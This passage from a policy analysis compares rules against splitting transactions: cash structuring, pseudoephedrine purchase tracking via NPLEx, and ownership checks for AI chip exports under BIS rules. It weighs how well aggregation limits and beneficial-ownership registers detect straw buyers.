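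Owners who had earned their money lawfully could still have structured it. Some may have known about the reports and divided their cash to avoid the bother. But agents usually interviewed owners after seizing the money, so the IRS often didn't learn their reasons until then. In 54 investigations, the owners gave explanations that TIGTA considered realistic, and in 43 of those, TIGTA found no evidence that the IRS had considered the explanations. Agents advised people of rights such as the right to remain silent in only five of 229 interviews. In 37 investigations, the government seemed to have offered not to prosecute in order to settle the forfeiture case.

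The head of IRS Criminal Investigation replied that his agents had never broken the law, which does not distinguish between legal and illegal money, according to Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*. He was right about the law, but TIGTA's complaint was that the IRS was using a forfeiture programme meant for criminal enterprises mostly on businesses whose only suspected offence was how they banked their cash. Those cases may have been easier, since agents could build them from bank records without finding an underlying crime.

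The IRS changed its policy before TIGTA published its review. In October 2014, it said it would stop seizing lawfully earned money for structuring alone, except in special circumstances. The Justice Department announced a similar policy in March 2015. The number of investigations with seizures had already been falling, but it dropped from 171 to 22 in the first fiscal year under the new policy.

An agency can reverse its own policy, so members of Congress wanted a law. In April 2017, they reintroduced the RESPECT Act, a bill to restrict such seizures (Money Laundering News, 2017). Congress adopted the main restrictions two years later in the Taxpayer First Act. Since July 2019, the IRS has been able to seize property for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or was structured to conceal another crime. The owner can also ask for a prompt court hearing.

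The 2019 law restricts seizures by the IRS but leaves section 5324 unchanged. A shop owner who splits up lawfully earned cash to avoid CTRs still commits a crime and can be charged, but she is much less likely to lose the money before anyone has questioned her about it.

### A higher limit for most, a lower one near the border

Adjusted for inflation since 1972, the $10,000 limit would have been about $72,880 in 2023. GAO calculated that an adjusted limit would have reduced the number of CTRs by at least 90% in every year since 2014. GAO recommended that FinCEN find ways to reduce unused reports and simplify the aggregation rules, and FinCEN agreed.

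The American Bankers Association wants a limit of at least $30,000 and simpler rules for adding up transactions. Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute argues for adjusting the limit for inflation, noting that $10,000 would have bought two Corvettes when the Treasury chose the figure. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the department was considering higher limits for both CTRs and SARs, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). He also suggested taking into account how long a bank has known a customer.

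A limit of $30,000 would let people who now divide $25,000 deposit it all at once, and many cash businesses would no longer come near the limit. Investigators would lose the CTRs on transactions between $10,000 and $30,000. That loss may be small because so few CTRs start investigations, but it would include some records that investigators consult later.

Near the Mexican border, the Treasury has instead lowered the reporting threshold. In March 2025, FinCEN ordered money services businesses, such as cheque cashers and money transmitters, in 30 ZIP codes in California and Texas to file CTRs at a $200 threshold (FinCEN, 2025). A federal court temporarily blocked the order, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases new southwest border geographic targeting order* (2025). That September, FinCEN replaced it with an order that set the threshold at $1,000.

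The current version is FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026), which runs from 3 September 2026 to 1 March 2027. It covers cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000 at money services businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico, although court injunctions exempt some of the Texas firms. Larger transactions already require an ordinary currency transaction report (CTR).

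The ban on structuring applies to this threshold too. Someone in El Paso who wants to wire $1,500 in cash and sends $750 twice to avoid a report may be committing the same offence as Ratzlaf did with $100,000. The business may not have to report its suspicion, because the SAR rules for these firms start at $2,000, but FinCEN encourages them to file voluntarily.

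## Did adding up purchases across sellers work for precursor chemicals?

Most US pharmacies check a shared database before they sell pseudoephedrine, the decongestant used to make methamphetamine. They refuse the sale if the customer has already bought the legal limit, even at another pharmacy. The database makes it hard for one person to exceed the limit under one name, but methamphetamine makers got around it by recruiting more people to buy for them.

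Pseudoephedrine is a *precursor*, a chemical that can be made into an illegal drug. US law regulates bulk sales of precursors separately from shop sales of cold remedies. The bulk rules date from 1989 and work much like cash reporting rules.

### Bulk chemicals

Under section 802 of title 21 of the US Code, the Attorney General can set a threshold for each listed chemical, including "a cumulative threshold amount for multiple transactions". A seller must keep a record of any sale that reaches the threshold, and must report some of these sales. The statute doesn't specify the period for adding up transactions, but the regulation, in eCFR's *Maintenance of records*, sets it at a calendar month.

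The thresholds range from 1 gram to more than a tonne, apart from one set at zero. The threshold for benzaldehyde, an almond flavouring and drug precursor, is 4 kilograms in a calendar month. If a food company buys 3 kilograms on 10 March and 2 kilograms on 24 March, the supplier must keep a record because the total is 5 kilograms. If the second order comes on 1 April, neither month reaches the threshold. LPP, the repealed exemption for AI chips, had the same weakness because its count restarted every 1 January.

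A supplier with several sites must be able to detect customers who buy from more than one of them to stay below the threshold. It doesn't have to find out what its competitors have sold, at least for exports. The Drug Enforcement Administration's *Guidance on Reporting Cumulative Threshold Transactions* tells each exporter to add up its own shipments of a chemical to each customer, so a foreign buyer with five US suppliers has five separate totals. An importer must add up what it receives from all its suppliers, which is easy because it placed the orders. The guidance doesn't cover sales within the United States, but presumably each seller counts only its own.

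For some chemicals, the regulation doesn't add up sales. Sellers compare each domestic sale of acetone, toluene and a third common solvent with the threshold separately, probably because adding them up would create a lot of paperwork about ordinary customers. Other chemicals, including pseudoephedrine except at retail, have no threshold, so the regulation covers every sale. A wholesale customer gains nothing by splitting an order for pseudoephedrine, just as a Brazilian company now gains nothing by splitting an order for AI chips.

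Splitting is also a crime. The U.S. Code's *Prohibited acts A* (2020) applies to any buyer or seller who "receives or distributes" a reportable amount of a listed chemical in units small enough to avoid records or reports, if they intend to evade those requirements. The maximum sentence is ten years, twice the usual maximum for structuring cash.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2005 Federal Sentencing Guidelines* call this "structuring chemical transactions". The recommended sentence depends on whether the defendant knew, or had reason to believe, that someone would use the chemical to make an illegal drug. Defendants who had no such knowledge or reason start at level 6 on a 43-level scale. A company that split orders only to avoid paperwork would face a much lighter sentence than a drug supplier.

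### Separate logbooks at the pharmacy

Oklahoma began restricting retail sales of pseudoephedrine in 2004, and Congress followed with the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act, which took effect in 2006. According to GAO's *Drug Control* (2013), the act limits each customer to 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams in 30 days. Shops must keep the medicine behind the counter or in a locked cabinet, check the customer's identity and record each sale in a logbook entry that the customer signs.

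Few customers come near these limits. *2014 Follow-up Report* (Mattson 2014), written for Tennessee's comptroller, found that about 460,000 people bought pseudoephedrine or similar precursors in the state in the first half of 2013. Each could have bought 54 grams in that time, but 80% bought less than five grams. High limits let most people with colds buy what they need, but they also let each recruited buyer purchase a large amount for someone else.

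The act allowed paper logbooks, and each shop kept its own. A man who bought 3.6 grams at each of six pharmacies in one day would have 21.6 grams, more than twice the 30-day limit, but each logbook would show one ordinary sale. To catch him, an officer would have to visit all six shops and compare the entries. Police Magazine reported that in Iowa, before the state had a tracking system, a buyer could get the limit at a Hy-Vee supermarket and then cross the street to buy more at Walgreens.

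### How a stop-sale system works

States responded by requiring shops to enter their sales in a common database. Most now use the National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx), a *stop-sale system*, which checks a buyer's past purchases and blocks a sale that would exceed the limit. A sale goes through these steps:

1. The customer shows identification, and the pharmacist enters the customer's details and the amount requested.
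2. NPLEx looks up that person's purchases at participating shops, including those in other states.
3. The software adds the new purchase to the earlier ones and compares the totals with the federal and state limits.
4. If the totals are within the limits, the pharmacist completes the sale and the system logs it. If not, a stop-sale alert appears at the till.
5. The pharmacist can override the alert in certain situations, such as a threat of violence. The log then includes the sale as an *exceedance*.

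NPLEx can also block customers who are too young or, in some states, have been convicted of making methamphetamine. Some states require a record of failed attempts to buy as well as sales, as in the Iowa Administrative Code. If the system breaks down, a shop may have to record sales on paper, as in Michigan's 2025 *House Bill No. 4947*. Those purchases presumably don't count towards the limit at other shops until somebody enters them in the system.

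The system has grown steadily. The National Association of Drug Diversion Investigators (NADDI, 2018), which provides NPLEx to the states, published figures for 2017. The Consumer Healthcare Products Association (CHPA, 2025), which represents manufacturers of non-prescription medicines, published the latest figures.

| Period | States | Purchases | Boxes blocked | Grams blocked | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
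| 2011 | 11 | 15.5 million | 484,325 | 1.14 million | GAO |
| January to July 2012 | 17 | 18.7 million | 576,840 | 1.41 million | GAO |
| 2017 | 34 | Not given | 1,788,808 | 4.69 million | NADDI |
| 2024 | 38 | Not given | Nearly 2 million | Over 5 million | CHPA |

In 2011, NPLEx blocked 435,406 purchase attempts, about 2.7% of the total. The share was about 2.6% in the first seven months of 2012.

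CHPA presents the grams in blocked sales as medicine kept from "potential criminals". Some of it surely was, but a parent buying for three children with hay fever can also exceed the limit. A methamphetamine maker whose purchase is blocked can send a friend to the same shop an hour later, so a blocked sale doesn't necessarily mean less methamphetamine gets made. The total also leaves out purchases that people never attempted because they knew the system would stop them.

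The manufacturers have a stake in these figures. They pay for NPLEx, which is free for shops and police, and the main alternative, requiring a prescription, would probably reduce their sales. Mississippi became the first state to make all manufacturers of these medicines share the cost, according to CHPA.

### What happened to methamphetamine labs

Police reported more than 24,000 methamphetamine lab incidents in 2004. The number fell to about 7,000 in 2007, then rose above 15,000 in 2010. An "incident" can be a working lab, a dump site, or a find of chemicals or glassware.

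Officials told GAO that the sales restrictions of 2004 to 2006 were the main reason for the fall. If they were right, most of the improvement came before many states had electronic tracking, when a determined buyer could still go from shop to shop. Having to ask at the counter, show identification and sign a book may have put off many buyers until they found ways around these requirements.

The officials said incidents later rose because methamphetamine makers had begun recruiting groups of buyers and had learned to make small batches in a plastic bottle with less pseudoephedrine. The second change makes the totals harder to interpret. A bottle and a lab that makes ten pounds at a time each count as one incident, so incidents can double without the amount of methamphetamine doubling.

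GAO looked at the three states that had used electronic tracking the longest. In Kentucky, lab incidents rose from 442 in 2008, when tracking began, to 1,758 in 2011. Between 2006 and 2011, they rose from 223 to 1,006 in Oklahoma and from 903 to 2,326 in Tennessee. GAO concluded that tracking helped enforce each person's limit but had not reduced lab incidents, partly because of smurfing.

The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. GAO didn't compare the three states with similar states that had no tracking, so incidents might have risen even faster without tracking. Tennessee was also a poor test of blocking sales, because until 2012 its system reported excessive purchases to police without stopping them. GAO built a statistical model with comparison states, but only to test Oregon's prescription requirement.

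### Tennessee before and after NPLEx

Tennessee began using NPLEx in January 2012, and the comptroller's office reviewed the results twice. Mattson's follow-up has the more useful figures.

| Year | Lab incidents in Tennessee | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2,082 | 173.5 |
| 2011 | 1,687 | 140.6 |
| 2012 (NPLEx begins) | 1,811 | 150.9 |
| 2013, January to October | 1,485 | 148.5 |

Incidents rose by 7% from 2011 to 2012, the first year of NPLEx, but 2011 is a poor baseline. Federal money for cleaning up labs was unavailable from March to June that year, and officials said police then looked less actively for labs. Incidents in 2012 were 13% lower than in 2010, though some of that fall may have happened before NPLEx started.

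Mattson estimated that recorded sales fell by about 2% from 2011 to 2012, though only 65% of pharmacies had supplied data for 2011. Purchases then fell by 10% in the first ten months of 2013 compared with the same months of 2012. Blocked attempts fell by 34%, from 39,352 to 26,041. Fewer people may have been trying to exceed the limit, or buyers may have learned to use other people's names.

Lab incidents also fell during 2013, from an average of 183 a month through May to 114 a month from June to October. The state's methamphetamine task force gave several reasons, including lower sales, new local prescription rules, federal prosecutions and possibly less money for finding labs, but it didn't credit NPLEx.

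Six other states with many labs began using NPLEx between 2010 and 2012 and provide a rough comparison. Over those two years, lab incidents rose by 72% in Illinois, 35% in Indiana and 1% in Missouri, but fell by 58% in Alabama, 37% in Florida and 31% in Michigan. In Ohio, which didn't require tracking, they rose by 85%. Mattson found no consistent trend and no apparent link between the share of sales a state blocked and the change in its lab incidents.

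This was not a controlled study either. The states adopted NPLEx at different times and often changed other rules too. The counts are also unreliable. For 2011, the federal database has 2,339 incidents in Tennessee, compared with 1,687 in the state's own records. According to Mattson, CHPA argued that Tennessee's high numbers partly reflected the vigilance of its police. If so, a fall in the numbers could also mean that police were looking less hard.

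The effect of the blocks also depends on how much pseudoephedrine was going to labs, which nobody knew. The Tennessee Comptroller of the Treasury's *Comptroller Releases Report on Methamphetamine Production in Tennessee* (2013) gives CHPA's estimate of 3% to 5% and the task force's estimate of 30% to 70%.

In the first ten months of 2012, Tennessee shops sold about 3.1 million grams, and NPLEx blocked about 112,500. If 4% of sales went to labs, methamphetamine makers got about 125,000 grams, roughly as much as NPLEx blocked. If 50% did, they got nearly 1.6 million grams, about 14 times the amount blocked. At 50%, NPLEx was a minor obstacle even if every blocked box was meant for a lab.

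### Why later figures can't settle it

NADDI reported that lab seizures fell by 67% between 2012 and 2016 and presented this as a success for NPLEx. (NADDI counted 9,134 seizures in 2012, while Mattson's federal data has 13,121 incidents.) But American labs were losing their market to imports during the same period. Mexican drug organisations already supplied about 80% of the methamphetamine in the United States by the time of GAO's review, and users who can buy it cheaply have little reason to risk making it.

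Police in Iowa responded to about 1,500 meth labs in 2004 and 33 in most of 2017. The usual explanation, as in the headline of The Gazette's *Iowa meth labs give way to drug cartels* (2017), is that cartels replaced the labs. Mexican producers can also make the drug without pseudoephedrine, so purchase limits at American pharmacies don't affect them.

Legal demand for pseudoephedrine has shrunk too. The DEA's estimate of the country's annual need was 64% lower for 2025 than for 2008. Because there are fewer labs and less medicine on sale, isolating the effect of NPLEx would take a careful comparison between states.

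### The system added up shops, not recruits

NPLEx's *counting unit* is the person named on the identification. Unlike paper logbooks, it adds up everything that person buys across participating shops, but it doesn't combine the purchases of different people buying for the same methamphetamine maker.

Suppose someone making the drug sends one buyer to ten pharmacies. With paper logbooks, the buyer can collect 36 grams in a day. NPLEx stops the buyer at 3.6 grams that day and at 9 grams over 30 days. But ten recruited buyers can collect 90 grams in 30 days, and NPLEx approves every sale because none of them has exceeded the limit. The purchases are still illegal if the recruits know what the medicine is for, but the pharmacist can't tell from the log whether they know.

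Recruits were easy to find. Police told GAO that buyers included students, homeless people, the elderly and gang members. A box that cost $7 or less could sell for $30 to $100. Police Magazine reported that methamphetamine makers in Iowa paid their recruits $25 to $50 a box.

False IDs let a small group buy as much as a larger one. In 2012, police in Tennessee found a ring of at least eight people who had used more than 70 false IDs over nine months to buy over 664 grams. They bought an average of about 9 grams per ID, which is one 30-day allowance. The tracking system blocked only one of their purchases, of 2.4 grams.

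Yet eight people using their real names could have bought almost as much. At 9 grams each every 30 days, they would have collected about 650 grams in nine months without having a purchase blocked. The false IDs kept the buyers' real names out of the log and may have let them buy faster. Better identity checks would have made the ring easier to trace but might not have reduced how much it could buy.

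### Did the logs help police find buying groups?

Supporters of NPLEx can reply that blocking sales is only part of its purpose. Police can use the log to see who bought what, where and when, which may help them find a group that the limit doesn't stop. If four people buy the maximum at one pharmacy within ten minutes, and the same four do so at another pharmacy an hour later, they are probably working together.

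There is some evidence that the purchase records helped police investigate buyers. A Tennessee task force put a known suspect on an NPLEx watch list, received an email when he bought pseudoephedrine, and found that he had sold it to a methamphetamine maker in Mississippi. Police in Iowa used the records after identifying suspects, to estimate how much the suspects had bought and to find shops that might have them on video. NADDI counted 9,500 police users of NPLEx in 2017. The credit-reporting company Equifax, which offers the software, also advertises tools to "detect illegal purchasing rings". Its page *NPLEx* quotes an Alabama detective who said the system made smurfing easier to investigate.

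The testimonial is advertising, and the Tennessee case began with a suspect police already knew. Some officers told GAO they found labs mainly through informants, complaints and traffic stops, and used the log later for evidence. False IDs also made the records less reliable, so prosecutors often wanted officers to watch the purchases in person. Neither GAO nor Mattson counted how many buying groups police found because of the log.

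Blocking a sale can make an investigation harder. Under their earlier systems, police in Indiana and Tennessee could see who had exceeded the limit and use that offence to get a search warrant. NPLEx prevents the offence, so the log now shows the same person buying only what the law allows. A regulator that wants to find the people behind split purchases might therefore prefer to let some suspicious sales go through, but that would be much riskier with AI chips than with cold medicine.

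The 5% fall in the number of pseudoephedrine buyers in Tennessee doesn't show that smurfing was uncommon, though CHPA cited it as evidence of that. If 20,000 people stopped buying cold medicine and methamphetamine makers recruited 1,000 new buyers, the total would still fall.

### Would AI chips be easier?

BIS doesn't currently exempt small orders of AI chips from licensing, so a stop-sale system would have no purchase limit to enforce. Such a system could matter if BIS brought back an exemption like LPP, or if it limited the total computing power a Chinese company could rent across all data centres. Only some of the differences between the chemical and chip markets would help a chip regulator.

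| | Pseudoephedrine | AI chips, under an exemption like LPP |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers | More than 42,000 shops in the system | A few chip designers, their server makers and an unknown number of resellers |
| Price | $7 or less for a box | About $30,000 for an H100 |
| Buyers | About 460,000 in Tennessee in six months | Mostly organisations, and far fewer |
| One full allowance | 9 grams, or a few boxes | 1,700 H100s, or about $51 million |
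| A straw buyer | A person with identification and a little cash | A company with a bank account, a plausible business and a lot of money |
| After the sale | The buyer uses it up | The chips can run for years |

Equifax's *Methcheck* says the system connects 42,000 shops and covers 90% of US transactions. Connecting the main chip suppliers should be much easier. Resellers would be harder, because buyers who wanted to avoid the count could look for one outside the system, perhaps in another country.

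If only a few hundred companies a year bought anything close to 1,700 chips, an official could also look at every new buyer and ask where its money came from. That isn't practical in pharmacies, where NPLEx handles more than 120,000 transactions a day and software has to decide almost all of them.

The high price of chips is only a limited deterrent to straw buyers. Methamphetamine makers found it worthwhile to pay recruits several times the shop price of a box. If a convincing shell firm costs $100,000 to set up, it adds only 0.2% to the $51 million price of 1,700 H100s. Paying for the chips without exposing the real buyer is harder. A recruit can carry enough cash for a few boxes, but a shell firm needs someone to supply the $51 million, and that payment may lead back to the real buyer. Payments from China and Hong Kong helped expose several of the chip-smuggling schemes.

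A methamphetamine maker uses up the medicine and has to send the recruits out again the next month, which gives police more chances to notice them. A chip buyer may need to split only one purchase to equip a data centre for years. But the chips are not used up and they draw a lot of power, so an inspector who becomes suspicious six months later may still find them in one building.

Identifying buyers looks like the hardest part of adding up chip purchases across sellers. NPLEx identifies buyers by government ID, and each person should have only one identity, so a methamphetamine maker who wants ten allowances has to find ten people or forge IDs. A chip buyer can register ten companies, each with its own name and genuine documents, without recruiting anyone who might reveal the scheme.

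## Can ownership checks show that several buyers are one?

Ownership checks can show that several chip buyers belong to one group if the group hasn't tried to hide it. They work poorly against someone who puts each company in a different person's name, because the official records then list the wrong owner. In most Asian trading centres, sellers also can't see the most useful records.

Adding up purchases requires knowing whether two buyers have the same owner, but BIS designed its ownership checks so that exporters find out whether a buyer is Chinese or belongs to a company BIS has restricted. If a Brazilian investor owns five cloud companies, five exporters can each check one of them, correctly conclude that it isn't restricted, and have no reason to tell anyone who owns it.

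### Headquarters, ownership and control

An exporter can look for the party behind a buyer in three ways. Under a *headquarters test*, it traces the buyer's ownership to the ultimate parent and checks which country that parent is run from. Under an *ownership test*, it adds up the shares held by certain people or companies and compares the total with a fixed percentage. Under a *control test*, it works out who makes the buyer's decisions, regardless of who owns its shares.

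In a simple corporate group, all three lead to the same place:

```
Beijing parent --100%--> Singapore holding company --100%--> Malaysian buyer
```

They come apart when two companies share the ownership. Suppose BIS has put companies A and B on a list of restricted parties:

```
Listed company A --30%--+
Listed company B --25%--+--> Buyer
Small investors  --45%--+
```

An ownership test set at 50% covers this buyer if it adds together A's and B's stakes, which total 55%, but not if it counts each owner separately. A headquarters test gives no clear answer because neither company has a majority, so the buyer may not have a parent. The result of a control test depends on how the shareholders behave, since A could run the company with 30% if the small investors never vote.

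A *nominee shareholder* holds shares in their own name on behalf of someone else:

```
Real owner --private agreement--> Nominee --100% on paper--> Buyer
```

Nominees are legal in many countries, and some people use them for privacy. An exporter that knew about the agreement could treat the real owner as the owner. If it has only the share register, it will get the wrong answer from both the headquarters test and the ownership test. To apply a control test, it would need evidence of who instructs the nominee, which is usually in private emails.

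In the last arrangement, the share register is accurate:

```
Founder --100% of shares-------------------> Buyer
Lender  --loan, veto, choice of director---> Buyer
```

The founder owns the company, but a lender may have more say over it if the lender has put up $51 million for chips, can veto any contract and can seize the chips if the founder disobeys. Only a control test would reveal this, and the exporter would have to read the loan agreement to apply that test.

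Someone who wants five allowances under a quantity limit could buy through five nominees or lend money to five founders. Only a control test would treat the buyers as one, but it is the hardest test for a seller to apply and the easiest to dispute afterwards.

### Did Chinese subsidiaries abroad need licences all along?

BIS has applied a headquarters test to AI chips since 17 November 2023, so an exporter needs a licence to supply Alibaba's business in Malaysia as well as its parent in China. In 2026, officials disagreed about whether this requirement had lapsed for a year.

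The confusion arose because BIS had moved the licence requirement for the most powerful chips into the AI Diffusion Rule, then decided in May 2025 not to enforce that rule. Exporters widely understood that the older controls on 45 countries, including China, still applied, but BIS said nothing about the rest of the world, according to Hawkins in *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips*. The only text that required a licence for a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia was now in a rule that BIS was not enforcing.

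An anonymous memo of 29 May 2026 set out this reading and quickly spread through the US government. Two days later, on a Sunday, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

A BIS spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the guidance clarified requirements "in place since 2023". A BIS official told Hawkins that anyone who had shipped chips to Chinese firms without a licence had broken the law. But Reuters' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments* described BIS as closing a potential loophole that the Commerce Department had created a year earlier. Some Trump officials privately believed such shipments had been legal until that Sunday. NVIDIA dismissed the loophole as a "social media story" and said its partners had never acted as if it existed.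 Some companies had kept applying for licences to supply Alibaba in Malaysia. Nobody has established whether others sold chips without a licence.

BIS has the better textual argument, because the requirement was never removed from the regulations. Its case for punishing an exporter that relied on its announcement would be weaker. BIS may have recognised this, since it told "bona fide operators" of data centres that they could keep using their chips until further notice. The law firm Baker McKenzie points out that BIS didn't define the term.

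In June, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the guidance also covers products containing the chips. This mattered because the supposed loophole concerned server makers. NVIDIA and AMD have separate restrictions on their own sales to Chinese customers. BIS repealed the Diffusion Rule in November 2026 but kept the requirement for Chinese-owned companies, so the dispute now mainly concerns shipments between May 2025 and May 2026.

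BIS still hasn't settled whether a company can have more than one ultimate parent. Baker McKenzie says exporters have asked this since 2023, and that BIS prolonged the debate by writing "ultimate parent companies" at one point in its guidance. Suppose a Beijing company and a Tokyo company each own half of a data-centre business in Vietnam. If one Chinese parent is enough to trigger the licence requirement, the business needs a licence for its chips. Under a quantity limit, it would also be unclear whether 1,000 chips bought by the business count towards the Beijing group's total, the Tokyo group's, or both.

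### The suspended 50% rule

Exporters need a licence to supply certain goods to companies and other organisations on BIS's *Entity List*. For years, the restrictions on a listed company didn't cover its separately incorporated foreign subsidiaries unless BIS listed them too. A listed company could therefore register a new subsidiary and order through it before BIS added it to the list.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), usually called the Affiliates Rule, took effect on 29 September 2025. It automatically extended the restrictions on listed parties to any foreign company they owned 50% or more, directly or indirectly. BIS took the 50% threshold from the Treasury, which has long used it for sanctions. BIS also applied the ownership test to its list of military end users and to some people and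 companies under Treasury sanctions.

Exporters had to add up the stakes of all the listed owners, so the buyer with 30% and 25% owners would have been restricted. They also had to repeat the sum at each level of a corporate chain. Kharon, a company that sells ownership data, gives this example:

```
Listed company A --35%--+
                        +--> Company C --50%--> Company D
Listed company B --15%--+
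```

A and B together own 50% of C, which makes C restricted. C owns 50% of D, so D is restricted too, although A and B's combined economic interest in D is only 25%. If A had instead owned 49% of D directly, with no other listed owners, D would not have been restricted. Any fixed percentage produces some results like this, but an exporter with the right ownership figures can at least calculate them.

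The exporter had to get the ownership figures. Under the Affiliates Rule, it could be liable even if it didn't know who owned the buyer. If it knew that a listed party held some of the shares but couldn't find out how many, it had to resolve the question, get a licence or find a licence exception that applied. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* reports that an exporter applying for a licence without the percentages had to explain how it had looked for them. The law firm hoped BIS would accept an internet search from a small exporter and wondered how much checking BIS expected when nothing looked wrong.

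The rule had gaps that matter for splitting purchases. It didn't apply to companies that a listed party controlled without owning half, such as the borrower in the loan example. BIS treated a large minority stake or a shared director only as a reason to investigate further. The rule also excluded US companies, even those wholly owned by listed foreign parties, and several of the smugglers prosecuted so far bought through companies formed in the United States. It also didn't cover a listed company's parents, though BIS told exporters to take care with them in the regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile.

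The Affiliates Rule is not in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it after six weeks as part of a trade truce with China. Federal Register's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) lists the original suspension as 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to 10 January 2027, when the rule will come back into force unless BIS acts again. Kharon attributes the extension to talks on a broader deal with China, so whether the rule returns probably depends more on those talks than on how well it worked.

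Even during the suspension, an exporter can't knowingly sell to a company acting as a front for a listed party. An AI chip buyer with a Chinese ultimate parent also still needs a licence under the headquarters test, whether or not the parent is listed.

If the Affiliates Rule returns, exporters will have to add up the owners' stakes in each buyer, but the rule won't total the chip purchases of buyers that share an owner. To detect splitting, someone has to find all the buyers that belong to one owner. The same ownership data could serve both purposes, but only if somebody collected it for every buyer in one place.

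### The duty to look for Chinese ownership

In its November 2026 rule on rented computing power, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires chip exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. BIS says this includes looking for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in D:5 countries or Macau.

This search is wider than the one the Affiliates Rule required, because it has no minimum ownership percentage and also covers control. But the licence requirement still depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. Suppose a Shanghai fund owns 8% of a Singapore cloud company and has a seat on its board. A data centre renting chips to the company should find that out, but the stake alone wouldn't make the cloud company Chinese under the headquarters test. The data centre would have to judge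 whether the fund had more influence than an 8% stake would normally give it.

The duty could help reveal splitting. If a data centre asks five customers who owns them and gets the same name each time, it will know they are connected. But it only has to look for Chinese owners, so it could stop asking once it was satisfied that all five had owners in Brazil, without learning whether they had the same owner.

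### What can a seller look up?

Most countries keep a register of companies. In Singapore, Malaysia and Hong Kong, anyone can buy an extract showing a company's directors and shareholders for a small fee. Many US states don't record shareholders. Where the shareholder is another company, the seller has to repeat the search, often in another country, until it finds a person or can't trace the ownership any further.

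Many governments also keep, or make companies keep, a separate record of beneficial owners, the people at the end of that chain. The international standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. FATF defines a beneficial owner as the natural person who ultimately owns or controls a company, so someone who controls a company without holding shares also counts. Since 2022, FATF has expected countries to have a central register or an equally efficient alternative. Countries may record only people who own more than a set percentage of a company, which can be no higher than 25%.

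FATF wants ownership information to be available to the authorities. It doesn't require countries to show it to a company selling servers, and most of the places that matter for chip sales don't.

| Place | Whom the company must name | Who can see the record | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Since March 2025, only foreign companies registered to do business there must file, and they needn't name US owners | Government agencies; some banks, with the company's consent | The company certifies its own filing |
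| Singapore | Anyone with more than 25% of the shares or votes, or significant control | Public agencies | The company asks its owners and files their answers |
| Malaysia | Anyone with at least 20%, or effective control | Mainly the authorities and people the owner authorises | The company asks its owners and files their answers |
| Hong Kong | Anyone with more than 25%, or significant control | Law enforcement, on request to the company; there is no central register | The company |
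| United Kingdom | Anyone with more than 25%, or significant control | Anyone, free of charge | The registrar checks identities, but not who really owns the shares |

The gap is widest in the United States. Congress created the federal register to expose shell firms, but companies formed in the United States are now permanently exempt. If a Houston shell firm orders 500 servers, neither the seller nor BIS can look up its beneficial owner in the register.

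Singapore requires more disclosure about nominees than most countries. Since June 2025, its companies have had to tell the registrar which of their directors and shareholders are nominees. The public can see that someone is a nominee, but not whom they represent. A seller that finds a nominee can ask the buyer whom the nominee represents. This only helps if the company has declared its nominees honestly.

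People can also split ownership to stay under these percentages, just as they split purchases to stay under quantity limits. If five relatives each hold 20% of a Singapore company and no one controls it by other means, none of them crosses the 25% threshold. Malaysia would require all five to be named, but not six relatives who each held a sixth.

A seller can also pay a private company to trace owners. BIS suggested this when it introduced the Affiliates Rule, since many exporters already used such services for Treasury sanctions. These companies combine registers, news reports and corporate filings from many countries, which saves the seller a lot of searching. But they will miss a private agreement that none of those sources mentions.

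### How reliable are the records?

The best-known evidence is a field experiment by Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, described in their book *Global Shell Games* (2014). They posed as consultants who wanted to set up companies and sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 incorporation agents in 182 countries. International standards require these agents to identify their customers. Some emails appeared to come from an ordinary customer, while others suggested corruption or a link to terrorism.

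In 48% of their replies, the agents didn't ask for proper identification, and in 22% they didn't ask for any identity documents. Agents in tax havens followed the international rules more often than agents in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Mentioning the rules didn't make agents more likely to follow them, and offering extra money to ignore them made agents less likely to ask for certified documents.

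At those rates, someone who wanted five companies without proper identification would need about ten replies. The researchers didn't complete the purchases, so some agents might have asked for documents later. The experiment dates from the early 2010s, before most of the registers in the table, and many countries have since tightened their rules for agents, so it is weaker evidence of how easily people can get an untraceable company now. A chip buyer would also need a bank account, and a bank would probably ask more questions than the agent did.

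Public registers had obvious errors too. *The Companies We Keep* (2018), a report by the campaign group Global Witness, found more than 4,000 beneficial owners listed as under two years old on the UK register. Britain has been phasing in identity checks for directors and owners since November 2025. These should remove such errors, but they won't detect an adult with a genuine passport who has agreed to hold shares for somebody else.

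FATF's 2022 review found that 52% of the countries it had assessed had adequate laws on company ownership, but only 9% were applying them effectively. These figures describe national systems, so they give little indication of how many individual register entries are wrong. Even if most entries are accurate, the few that a smuggler needs may be false. No audit seems to have measured how often a register would fail to connect two companies with the same owner, which is the error that matters most here.

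### Clues outside the share register

A seller can look for other signs that two buyers are connected. BIS publishes a list of *red flags*, warning signs that an exporter must look into before it ships. They include a customer with little or no business background, a product that doesn't fit the customer's business, and a freight forwarder named as the final destination. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS has also issued red flags and recommended checks specifically for AI chips. In that May 2025 guidance, BIS advised exporters to look closely at customers formed after the chip controls began in October 2022, and to check whether a data centre could power the chips.

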